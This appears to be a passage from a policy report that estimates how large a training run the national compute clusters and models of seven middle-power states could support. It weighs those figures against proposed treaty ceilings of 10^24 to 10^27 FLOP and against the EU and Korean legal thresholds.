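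Private investment has been much larger than public funding. The UK government counted £44 billion of private investment in AI data centres in the year before its July 2025 Compute Roadmap, against public plans of up to £2 billion. Most of this money buys hosted compute. The Loughton site could have supported a training run of 2×10^26 FLOP, ten times the largest run Isambard-AI could support, and according to ITPro it had been described as the country's largest "sovereign" AI data facility. Its developer, Nscale, is British, but Microsoft was its only customer and would have used the chips for its own cloud service. Microsoft withdrew in October 2026, after reports that the local grid could not supply enough power until the 2030s. OpenAI had reportedly paused another Nscale project, Stargate UK, in April over energy prices and regulation.

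### France

France's capacity for large training runs depends on one private company, Mistral. It borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for its own data centre, as Laurent (2026) reports in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*. By September a 40-megawatt hall near Paris was running, according to CzechCrunch's *ChatGPT z Paříže se přejmenoval a do kasy přiteklo 72 miliard*. If the hall holds those chips, it has nearly three kilowatts per chip, which suggests the higher-power GB200 generation or later. With 13,800 GB200-class chips, Mistral could complete 10^26 FLOP in 84 days and 1.2×10^26 in 100. With H100-class chips, it would reach about 5×10^25 in 100 days.

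Mistral would have to stop serving customers from the Paris hall to use all of it for training, and it is signing up more of them. In July, Microsoft committed to a multi-billion-dollar deal to use part of the computing capacity that Mistral is building in Europe (La Clé Publique, *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne*, 2026). A month later, five large companies and institutions, including the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French state's investment arm, Caisse des Dépôts, bought multi-year shares of capacity that did not yet exist (Stanciuc, *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, 2026). If half the Paris hall is free for training, the largest run Mistral could support is nearer 6×10^25 FLOP.

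Mistral's plans would quickly increase the size of the training runs it could support. It raised €3 billion in September 2026, in a round led by South Korea's Samsung Electronics, and aims for 200 megawatts of capacity in Europe by the end of 2027 and up to a gigawatt by 2030. With present chips, 200 megawatts at a single site would support a training run of 8×10^26 FLOP, and a gigawatt would support 4×10^27. But Mistral is already dividing its capacity between countries. Its Swedish site, at Borlänge, should open in 2027 with enough power for a run of about 9×10^25 FLOP. The site will add to what a French developer can train, but any treaty inspectors would have to get access from the Swedish government.

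Larger campuses are planned. Epoch AI's list of plans as of 2025 includes a one-gigawatt French campus with 500,000 chips in 2028 and names Mistral as a user. It also lists three sites planned by the French cloud company Sesterce, each of which could just exceed 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI discounted Sesterce's own chip counts because they did not match the power the company said it would have. The biggest projects have mixed ownership. Chatham House reports that France is building what would be Europe's largest AI campus with Nvidia and MGX, an Abu Dhabi-owned technology fund. Unless French developers have guaranteed time on those chips, the campus will add far more to the compute located in France than to the compute French developers can use.

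### Japan, South Korea and India

Japan has a public cluster about the size of Isambard-AI and a larger private fleet. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, a state research body, opened the third version of its ABCI supercomputer in January 2025 with 6,128 H200 chips, which match the H100's peak speed. Japanese companies and universities share the machine, which on its own could support a run of about 2×10^25 FLOP. The telecoms company SoftBank said in July 2025 that it had more than 10,000 Nvidia chips with a combined peak of 13.7 exaflops. SoftBank could reach 4.7×10^25 FLOP if it could use all of these chips in a single run, but they come from three generations and the company installed them in stages.

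SoftBank has also planned a 150-megawatt data centre in a former display factory at Sakai, near Osaka, and a site in Hokkaido that could grow beyond 300 megawatts. If filled with GB300s, the first would support training runs of about 6×10^26 FLOP and the second more than 10^27. SoftBank is a major investor in OpenAI, so some of that capacity may serve an American developer. Japan is currently a small player in AI hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes both Japan and the United Kingdom, which were once leading countries in supercomputing, as marginal.

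South Korea has gone further in buying chips with public money. In 2025 its government paid for about 13,000, most of them Nvidia B200s, a Blackwell-generation chip slightly slower than the GB300. Three cloud companies run them in their own data centres and keep part of the capacity. NHN Cloud received the largest share, about 7,600 chips, which could support a training run of 6×10^25 FLOP if they all worked as one cluster. The full purchase would reach about 9×10^25 FLOP, but the chips are spread over several sites.

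South Korea has much more hardware on order. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that it would supply the country with more than 260,000 chips over the following years. Up to 50,000 were for the government, similar numbers for each of Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai, and 60,000 for the internet company Naver. A 50,000-chip cluster could support a training run of 4×10^26 FLOP, and passing 10^27 would require combining at least three of the orders in one cluster. The Korean companies would own their chips, so the country could count on them much more than on a foreign cloud provider's data centre. But Samsung and Hyundai want theirs largely for factories, chip design and vehicles. Chatham House reports that the government announced a $75 billion investment in sovereign AI in June 2025 and that its lead strategist wants to control every layer of the technology.

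India is the clearest case of public compute spread across many providers. Under the IndiaAI Mission, part of a sovereign AI strategy that Chatham House puts at $1.25 billion, the government subsidises the hourly price of chips that private companies own. By late 2025 the scheme covered more than 38,000 chips of several types. If they were all H100s in one data centre, they could reach 1.3×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, but many are slower and they are split between different providers' data centres. The largest allocation to one developer is a better guide to the training runs India could support. In 2025 the government allotted the start-up Sarvam 4,096 H100s for six months, enough for 1.4×10^25 FLOP in 100 days or 2.5×10^25 over the full period.

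A single private project could change India's position. Reliance Industries, the country's largest conglomerate, plans a one-gigawatt data centre at Jamnagar, in Gujarat. Epoch AI estimates that it would hold 450,000 GB200s and gives 2027 as the planned date. The Indian-owned site could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in under four weeks. Reliance would also rent capacity to others, so how much an Indian AI developer could use would depend on what Reliance charges and which customers it accepts.

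### Hosted compute in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates will have far more compute on its territory than it controls. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts and will operate it with several American companies. The first large project there is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site for OpenAI. OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that the site will reach the full gigawatt in 2029. Epoch AI puts the finished site's peak speed at an estimated 2.5×10^21 FLOP/s, assuming chips improve by then. At 40 percent utilisation, the site would complete 10^24 FLOP in about 17 minutes and 10^27 in about 12 days.

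OpenAI would decide what to train at its site, keep the weights and choose who may use them, so hosting the site would not give the Emirates a model of its own. If the government seized the chips, it would probably lose the American suppliers and engineers it needs to keep them working. Emirati developers can train only on the share that G42 or another local body controls. In November 2025 the US Department of Commerce authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, subject to security and reporting conditions. In one cluster, those chips would support a training run of 3×10^26 FLOP. This US-set limit is a more realistic guide to what Emirati developers could train than the size of the campus.

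Hosting still gives the Emirates a reason to want high thresholds. The country gets rent, electricity sales, investment and favoured access to American AI from the campus because American companies want bigger sites than they can easily build at home. Under a training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, those companies would not need a gigawatt site to train models. The site could still run models for OpenAI's customers, but there would be less reason to build the other four gigawatts. A ceiling of 10^27 would reduce demand less, since a tenant could train many models just below it.

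A cap on processing speed would hurt a host much more than a ceiling on training compute. Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is one twenty-fifth of the estimated speed of Stargate UAE, and Miotti and colleagues propose a cap of 10^19 FLOP/s. Aguirre's cap would apply to running AI as well as training it, so the Emirates could not use most of the site as a single system. They might therefore accept a lower training ceiling in exchange for removing the speed cap, even though most people would consider the ceiling the treaty's main limit.

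Favoured access is the least certain part of what a host gets in return. CzechCrunch reports that in mid-June 2026 the American administration ordered Anthropic to cut foreign users off from its strongest models, and that the company withdrew the models entirely for a time. A host can therefore lose access while the machines continue to run on its soil.

Saudi Arabia is trying to own more of its compute. Its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns Humain, a company set up to build data centres and Arabic models. Humain's first phase is a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300s, according to an announcement quoted by Epoch AI. It would support a training run of 1.6×10^26 FLOP. Humain received the same American authorisation as G42, for up to 35,000 GB300s. Saudi Arabia already has about 2,800 GH200s in Shaheen III, a supercomputer at the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology.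 Shaheen III would need a little over 100 days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

Humain is also starting to lease capacity to foreign companies. In November 2025 it agreed to develop a 500-megawatt data centre for the American company xAI. That is all the capacity Humain had planned for 2030 when it announced its first phase. As foreign tenants' share grows, Saudi Arabia will have the same reasons as the Emirates to oppose a speed cap, as well as a direct interest in leaving Humain room to train.

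The two Gulf states are extreme cases of a common pattern. The TechRadar article cites an Oxford University study that found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries, with American and Chinese companies operating more than 90 percent of them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* adds that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it, because many companies rent capacity remotely. A developer in a follower state can likewise rent chips in the United States for as long as American companies and the American government allow it.

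### Training has to compete with inference

AI chips can be used for training or inference, and many of these purchases seem to be mainly for inference. More than half the budget of the next British machine will go on specialised inference hardware. Mistral, known for developing models, now also runs other companies' models on its servers, beginning with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to CzechCrunch, Mistral's new funding is going mainly into data centres rather than language models. Nvidia has promised the United Kingdom $250 million of computing over five years, but this is for testing the safety of AI agents, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*.

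A state that buys chips to serve hospitals, banks and ministries could have a cluster big enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run without ever attempting one. A cap on processing speed would affect that state more than a cap on training compute. If Mistral's 40-megawatt hall holds GB300-class chips, its peak speed is about 3.5×10^19 FLOP/s, more than three times the cap in Miotti and colleagues' proposal. Isambard-AI is within that cap, but 30 megawatts of GB300s at the next AIRR site would exceed it.

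Whether a state's clusters are public or private affects how quickly it can support larger training runs. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of public-sector clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year between 2019 and 2025, while that of private clusters grew by a factor of 2.7. At the public rate, a state starting with a cluster like Isambard-AI would need almost three years to support a run above 10^26 FLOP and nearly seven to support one above 10^27. At the private rate, it would need under two years for the first and about four for the second. Over a five-year treaty, a government that depends on its own machines, such as Britain's, has less to lose from a fixed ceiling than one whose companies are buying their own, such as South Korea's.

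### Reach against the proposed thresholds

In the table, "now" means that developers could complete the run in about 100 days using all of a working cluster that the state or a national company controls. The figures for Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf states rest largely on announcements from 2025, so these countries may now be able to support larger runs.

| State | Basis of the estimate | Reach (FLOP) | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
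|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Isambard-AI | 2×10^25 | Now | Now | Planned by 2030, if on one site | Beyond public plans |
| France | Mistral's Paris hall | 0.6–1.2×10^26 | Now | Now | Borderline | Announced for 2028–2030 |
| Japan | ABCI 3.0; SoftBank's fleet | 2–5×10^25 | Now | Now | Announced | Announced, no firm date |
| South Korea | Largest block of the 2025 public purchase | 6×10^25 | Now | Now | On order | Announced for 2028 |
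| India | Largest allocation to one developer | 1.4×10^25 | Now | Now | Scattered pool only | Announced for 2027 |
| United Arab Emirates | G42's authorised purchases | Up to 3×10^26 once delivered | Now | Probably now | Depends on deliveries | Hosted compute only |
| Saudi Arabia | Shaheen III; Humain's first phase | 10^25, rising to 1.6×10^26 | Now | Borderline | Humain's first phase | Announced for 2030 |

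The entries for 10^27 deserve the least weight. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* warns that planned systems often change, and Loughton shows that a project with a developer, a tenant and planning permission can still fail for lack of electricity. A cluster that could complete 10^27 FLOP in 100 days needs about 250 megawatts, five times the supply the Loughton project was waiting for.

A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would limit each of the seven to a tenth or less of its largest possible run. At 10^25, the effect would be uneven. The United Kingdom would give up about half of its largest possible run and India less than a third, while South Korea would give up more than four-fifths and France about nine-tenths if Mistral can use its whole hall. At 10^26, hardly any of them would lose a run they could make today, but the leaders would lose a great deal. In 2025 xAI was planning a cluster of 550,000 GB200s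 and GB300s in Memphis, which Epoch AI's figures imply could complete almost 5×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, about 40 times as much as Mistral's hall and 250 times as much as Isambard-AI.

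## Trained models: how close national projects come to the proposed lines

A cluster limits how large a training run a state's developers could attempt. Their finished models show how much of that capacity they have used and which proposed ceilings would already have stopped a national project.

### Estimating a model's training compute

Developers seldom publish a compute figure, so outsiders usually estimate one:

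training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it processes. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter for each token.

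Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which contain many small networks (the experts) and send each token through only a few. The formula counts only the active parameters, meaning those that a token passes through. Mistral Large 4, which the French company previewed on 6 October 2026, is one of these models. Maier (2026) explains in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that each token goes through 4 of its 128 experts and one shared expert. The model has about a trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active, so training takes 6 × 49 billion = 294 billion FLOP per token. Training would pass 10^24 FLOP at 3.4 trillion tokens, 10^25 at 34 trillion and 10^26 at 340 trillion.

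Mistral (2026) has since listed 52 billion active parameters in its documentation. Maier attributes the difference to the embedding and output layers, which convert tokens into numbers and back. With 52 billion active parameters, the model would pass 10^25 if trained on 32 trillion tokens. Mistral does not appear to have published the training token count, so we cannot tell from the formula alone whether Large 4 crossed that line.

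The formula also covers only the main training run. Developers use more compute on failed runs, small experiments and the answers a model generates as part of later training. The totals below would be higher if a treaty counted all of this.

### Mistral and the line at 10^25

The hardware gives a second estimate of Large 4's training compute. Mistral trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Training took roughly two months, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Each chip has a peak 16-bit speed of 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s, so the cluster could perform at most 4.9×10^25 operations in 60 days. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large distributed runs at 30 to 50 percent, so training Large 4 probably took between 1.5×10^25 and 2.5×10^25 FLOP.

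The middle of that range implies nearly 70 trillion tokens, almost twice the 36 trillion that Alibaba, one of China's leading developers, reported for its Qwen3 models in 2025. Mistral may have achieved lower utilisation, or spent part of the two months on something other than the main run. Still, the total exceeds 10^25 as long as the chips averaged more than about 20 percent of their peak. It almost certainly falls short of 10^26, because reaching that in two months would have required the chips to run at nearly their full 8-bit speed throughout.

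At 40 percent utilisation, a ceiling of 10^24 would have stopped the run after three days, and a ceiling of 10^25 after about a month. A ceiling of 10^26 would have had no effect. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, published in August 2026, treats France and Canada as boundary cases because each has a company that trains general-purpose models, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. It found that both companies' estimated compute was below 10^26 as of 30 July. Large 4 came out later but does not change that finding.

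Mistral's largest training runs have been near 10^25 FLOP for some time. Epoch AI estimates that the first Mistral Large, from early 2024, took 1.1×10^25 FLOP, though it labels the estimate low-precision. Mistral trained Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 H200 chips, which would have needed more than three months to reach 10^25. Epoch AI's figures put Large 4 at about the same compute as OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, and about half that of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Mistral's largest run has therefore perhaps doubled in more than two and a half years, whereas the growing follower in the theoretical example tripled its reach every year.

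A shortage of chips cannot fully explain this, since 3,800 is little more than a quarter of the 13,800 that Mistral borrowed money to buy. Serving customers probably explains some of the gap. The French government would see 10^26 as a distant limit if it judged by finished models, but would expect Mistral to pass it within a year or two if it judged by the company's planned 200 megawatts. The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* reports that Mistral intends to use its growing European capacity to train the model further. Under a treaty that counts all of a model's training, each further round would bring Large 4 closer to the limit.

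### National models in Asia and the Gulf

Other national developers had trained much smaller models by early 2026. South Korea has the most formal programme. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to compete for public chips and funding. The aim was to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of leading foreign models. The ministry planned to eliminate teams in successive rounds, and the first, in January 2026, eliminated Naver Cloud and the games company NC's AI subsidiary, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage.

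The ministry wanted models that Korean teams had trained from scratch. Naver, one of the country's strongest developers, failed that test because it had reused the weights of an image-reading component from Alibaba's Qwen. The decision is good evidence that the government, like the rival builder in the payoff model, would pay extra for independence. A state mainly interested in useful AI would have had little reason to reject a capable model over one imported part.

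The three surviving models used similar amounts of training compute. LG reported 23 billion active parameters and 11 trillion training tokens for K-EXAONE, which works out to 1.5×10^24 FLOP. SK Telecom's A.X K1, with 33 billion active parameters and about 10 trillion tokens, comes to 2×10^24 FLOP. Upstage's Solar Open, with 12 billion active parameters and 19.7 trillion tokens, comes to 1.4×10^24 FLOP. All three would have exceeded the Scher draft's ceiling, by a factor of two or less.

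India moved from adapting existing models to training its own from scratch in under a year. In May 2025 the start-up Sarvam released Sarvam-M, built on a Mistral model. In February 2026 it introduced its own 105-billion-parameter model, which has about 10 billion active parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, using roughly 7×10^23 FLOP. BharatGen, a publicly funded consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, presented Param2 at the same time. Param2 has 17 billion parameters, of which about 2.4 billion are active, so it would have to be trained on almost 70 trillion tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP. The government has also funded BharatGen to work towards a trillion-parameter model.

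Japan has supported both training models from scratch and building on existing ones. The National Institute of Informatics, a public research body, trained the 172-billion-parameter LLM-jp-3 from scratch on 2.1 trillion tokens, using about 2.2×10^24 FLOP. The e-commerce company Rakuten developed its AI 3.0 model with help from a government programme, apparently by building on DeepSeek's V3. In late 2025 Japanese newspapers reported plans for about ¥1 trillion of public support over five years for a new company that would build a trillion-parameter domestic model. The company would involve SoftBank and the developer Preferred Networks.

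The United Arab Emirates started earlier. In 2023 the state-funded Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens, using rented Amazon hardware. The run took 3.8×10^24 FLOP, more than was used for any of the three Korean models trained over two years later. The institute's later Falcon models have been smaller. Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) built K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and released it with G42 in September 2025. Three months later the university published K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens, using 5×10^24 FLOP.

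Saudi Arabia's state data authority, SDAIA, built some of its ALLaM models on Meta's Llama 2 and trained a 7-billion-parameter version from scratch on 5.2 trillion tokens, which took about 2×10^23 FLOP. The company Humain took over the models and launched a chatbot on a 34-billion-parameter version in August 2025. If that version is not a mixture of experts, its training would have passed 10^24 FLOP at about 5 trillion tokens and would need 49 trillion to pass 10^25. In August 2026, Mistral announced a link with Humain under the heading "Mistral x HUMAIN".

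The British programme has funded start-ups and shared computers instead of a single national language model, so the United Kingdom has no entry in the table. The figures outside France come from the developers' own parameter and token counts for models released by early 2026, and newer models may well be larger.

| Model | State | Active parameters × tokens | Estimated FLOP | Ceiling of 10^24 | Ceiling of 10^25 |
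|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 49 billion × unpublished | 1.5–2.5×10^25, from hardware | Stopped | Probably stopped |
| K2-V2 | United Arab Emirates | 70 billion × 12 trillion | 5×10^24 | Stopped | Allowed |
| Falcon 180B | United Arab Emirates | 180 billion × 3.5 trillion | 3.8×10^24 | Stopped | Allowed |
| LLM-jp-3 172B | Japan | 172 billion × 2.1 trillion | 2.2×10^24 | Stopped | Allowed |
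| A.X K1 | South Korea | 33 billion × 10 trillion | 2×10^24 | Stopped | Allowed |
| K-EXAONE | South Korea | 23 billion × 11 trillion | 1.5×10^24 | Stopped | Allowed |
| Solar Open | South Korea | 12 billion × 19.7 trillion | 1.4×10^24 | Stopped | Allowed |
| Sarvam 105B | India | 10 billion × 12 trillion | 7×10^23 | Allowed | Allowed |
| ALLaM 7B, from scratch | Saudi Arabia | 7 billion × 5.2 trillion | 2×10^23 | Allowed | Allowed |

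The Scher draft's ceiling of 10^24 would have stopped seven of the nine models, and its licensing threshold of 10^22 would have required approval for the other two. A ceiling of 10^25 would have affected only Mistral, and a ceiling of 10^27 would have affected nobody. The choice between 10^24 and 10^25 therefore matters more to existing national programmes than the choice between 10^25 and 10^27.

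Most of these developers had used only a small part of their country's capacity. South Korea's largest block of public chips could support a run with about 30 times the training compute of A.X K1, and Sarvam's allocation could support one with about 20 times that of its 105-billion-parameter model. Some of that hardware arrived too late for these models, and the teams had to share it. A ceiling of 10^25 would rule out runs that these countries could make but had not yet attempted, while 10^24 would ban projects on the scale that ministers had already announced and funded. Governments usually defend existing programmes harder than unused capacity, so a negotiator might meet less resistance at 10^25 than the hardware figures alone would lead one to expect.

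The trillion-parameter targets in India and Japan do not show how high a threshold either state would need, because training compute depends on active rather than total parameters. Training a model like Large 4, which has a trillion parameters but only 49 billion active, on 20 trillion tokens takes 5.9×10^24 FLOP. If all trillion parameters were active, it would take 1.2×10^26 FLOP. Developers now generally choose the design that needs less compute, so the next round of national models is more likely to be near 10^25 FLOP than 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

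### Whose model counts

Britain's position depends on how a treaty deals with Google DeepMind. The company started in London in 2010 and is still based there, but Google, an American corporation, bought it in 2014. Google owns DeepMind's Gemini models and trains them on its own chips, largely outside the United Kingdom.

A single worldwide ceiling would forbid the same Gemini training runs whichever country they were attributed to. Attribution would, however, affect which government has to stop an illegal run, which one applies for a licence, and which states count as AI powers when the treaty's parties distribute votes or exemptions.

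If a treaty assigned training runs to countries by the developer's owner, Gemini would count as American, and the largest British run would be the largest that Isambard-AI or a local start-up could carry out. A ceiling of 10^26 would then not constrain British-owned developers, though the country could still lose DeepMind jobs and investment. If the treaty went by the developer's headquarters, the United Kingdom would become one of the leaders. It would have a stronger claim to a seat on a body like the Scher draft's Executive Council, but it would also have to police one of the world's largest AI developers.

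Counting training runs by where the chips are would affect other states more. The Emirates would be responsible for anything OpenAI trained in Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia for xAI's runs at a Humain data centre, and Sweden for part of Mistral's work.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* counts developers by headquarters. Its underlying question is whether a state can regulate at the point where developers determine a model's capabilities. Britain can only partly do this with DeepMind. British law applies to the researchers in London, but the American parent controls the chips and weights and could move the work elsewhere.

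The British government would probably like its duties to depend on who owns a developer and its influence on where the developer has its headquarters. DeepMind also gives it a reason, unrelated to public compute, to dislike a low ceiling. In the payoff model, the jobs, tax and expertise the company brings would raise m, the benefit a follower draws from the leaders' AI. That makes the United Kingdom somewhat more like the importer and less like the rival builder, although Isambard-AI and the Sovereign AI Fund have the opposite effect.

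### How followers gain capability under a low ceiling

Followers can improve their models without larger training runs through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger existing "teacher". The student needs relatively little computation because it only has to imitate good answers, often written out step by step, that the teacher has already learned to produce.

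In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is trained to favour the approaches that succeed. DeepSeek then fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing reasoning generated by R1. One of these fine-tuned models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a well-known American mathematics competition. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning solved 47 percent.

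If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice, training the student took 6 × 32 billion × 8 billion tokens, or about 1.5×10^21 FLOP. That is less than a sixth of the Scher draft's licensing threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate R1 itself at about 4×10^24 FLOP, more than 2,000 times as much. A treaty that counted only the new training would therefore let any of the seven use this method without a licence.

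Results in mathematics make distillation look more effective than it generally is, because a developer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. Student models usually remain weaker than their teachers across a wider range of tasks, and they cannot keep improving by imitation once they have caught up. If a ceiling stopped the United States and China from training better teacher models, their followers would eventually run out of new things to copy. But existing open-weight models would still provide years of material, and a government could not easily recall weights that thousands of people had downloaded.

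A developer can also build a national model by fine-tuning someone else's weights on ordinary data, adding knowledge of a local language, legal system or industry for a fraction of the original training cost. Rakuten's model, K2 Think, Sarvam-M and the early ALLaM models all started from foreign weights. This route conflicts with the seven governments' aim of independence, as Naver's elimination showed, but a low ceiling would make it much more attractive to them.

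Better methods can also replace compute. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis scored the Large 4 preview at 38 on its general index, the highest for any model from outside the United States and China. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Tom's Hardware) lists at least five Chinese open models with higher scores. One of them, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored 42 with 18 billion active parameters, so training it takes about 37 percent as much compute per token as training Large 4. The two companies may have trained on very different numbers of tokens, but the comparison suggests that Mistral could improve considerably without a larger training run.

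A low ceiling might not slow the search for such methods much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute needed to develop each. The requirements of the resource-intensive innovations doubled every year, but the analysis suggests that compute caps alone would not slow progress much. Barnett also co-wrote the Scher draft, whose restrictions on research would weigh heavily on Japan and the United Kingdom, which have strong universities and modest clusters.

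### What limits on post-training would change

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after the main training run, including fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning. Mistral reports that three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, from 28 percent in the preview to 41 percent in the weights released at the end of October. Mistral chose which results to report, although Artificial Analysis gave the preview a similar 27 percent. The parameter count barely changed, and Mistral did not need to repeat the main run.

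The Scher draft allows 10^23 FLOP for adapting existing models. For a model the size of Large 4, that is enough for fine-tuning on about 340 billion tokens, which could add a new language and allow a good deal of distillation. It is not enough for three weeks of reinforcement learning on a large cluster. At 40 percent utilisation, 55 of Mistral's chips would use up the allowance in three weeks, and all 3,800 would do so in a little over seven hours.

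If Saudi Arabia dropped its from-scratch models and built the next ALLaM on Mistral's Large 4, it could accept a ban on new runs above 10^24 FLOP, because Mistral had completed the most compute-intensive training before the treaty began. But it would have only 10^23 FLOP to make the model good at Arabic, reasoning and office work, and later improvements would presumably count against the same limit.

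Aguirre's causal-history count would add at least R1's 4×10^24 FLOP to the 1.5×10^21 used to train R1's distilled student, and about 3.5×10^24 from Qwen2.5 to K2 Think's total. Both totals are far below his own ceiling of 10^27, so the rule would hardly affect followers at that level. If negotiators combined the count with a ceiling of 10^24, both models would be illegal, however little training their developers had added. The combination would be hardest on states that had saved money by adapting foreign models, and a government might accept either the count or the lower ceiling but refuse the two together.

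The leaders, the United States and China, also rely on post-training, so a strict limit on it would hold them back too. But they would start from stronger models, and a freeze on further training would preserve their advantage. A state trying to build rival models should therefore want a low ceiling on new training runs and generous limits on distillation and fine-tuning. A risk-averse state would want tight limits on distillation and fine-tuning, because it would worry that generous ones let everyone's models grow more dangerous.

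Tight limits would be hard to check without intrusive inspections. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to begin by establishing whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. Reinforcement learning blurs that distinction because much of it consists of generating answers, as a model does for customers. Inspectors would therefore have to look closely even at data centres that mostly serve users, such as Mistral's Paris hall. One possible check is to rerun a declared workload and compare the results. Koopmanschap and Barten find this check in only three of the eight proposals they examine. Rerunning the workload would require the model and its training data, which for a national project might include government or medical records.

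## The thresholds these states have written into their own laws

A government that writes a compute threshold into domestic law has to decide how much regulation to impose on its own developers. Two such thresholds apply among the seven states. The European Union's, which binds France, is 10^25 FLOP, and South Korea's is 10^26 FLOP. A developer that passes either threshold must assess the risks and report to the authorities, but it needs no licence and may go on training and selling its model.

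These laws are therefore a mild test of what a government will accept. A duty in EU or Korean law affects national developers in their home market, but it affects American and Chinese developers only when they sell there. A treaty ceiling at the same figure would stop their largest training runs everywhere, so a rival builder could resist the rule at home and still support the same threshold in a treaty.

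### The European threshold at 10^25 FLOP

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and its rules have applied since 2 August 2025. A model falls into the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, a developer can contest this presumption by showing that the model, based on its capabilities, presents no systemic risk.

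A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. Its tests of the model must include attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour, and it must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

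The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* gives a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose. Its developer has to document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Every national model in the earlier comparison, even Saudi Arabia's 7-billion-parameter ALLaM, is above 10^23 FLOP and would come under these rules if its developer sold it in the EU. Developers who publish their weights under an open licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model is in the systemic-risk class. Crossing 10^25 FLOP therefore adds more duties for Mistral, which often publishes its weights, than for a developer that does not.

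The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were then developing. A passage in the Act's preamble, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, calls for adjusting the threshold over time to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but if it is to capture only the most advanced models, it has to rise as the leading companies' training runs grow. The Commission can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member governments block the change, so France can lobby for a higher threshold but cannot set one.

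France is the only one of the seven states with a national developer that appears to have triggered the heaviest duties in its own law, because Mistral's Large 4 probably passed the threshold. Mistral seems able to operate under these duties. In July 2025 it joined dozens of European companies in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the Act, but within days it announced that it would sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice, which describes how developers can meet the duties. It has since kept training larger models.

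### France's resistance in 2023

France had tried to keep binding rules for such models out of the Act. In autumn 2023 the European Parliament, the member governments and the Commission were negotiating the final text and had made progress on a graduated scheme with stricter duties for more powerful foundation models, then the term for general models on which other companies build products. In November France, Germany and Italy turned against the scheme. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm following the talks, attributed this to pressure from AI companies in the three countries and warned that the reversal could endanger the whole Act.

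The three governments set out their position in a joint paper that several news organisations obtained. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that they wanted codes of conduct with no penalties at first. According to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), they opposed any statutory regulation of foundation models and objected to "untested norms". Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* described a plan in which developers would publish data sheets on each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would draw up guidelines.

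According to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, the paper's central argument was that the danger lies in the applications of AI rather than in the technology itself. Anyone who accepts that has little reason to want a compute threshold, in domestic law or in a treaty, because the size of a training run does not determine how people will use the model.

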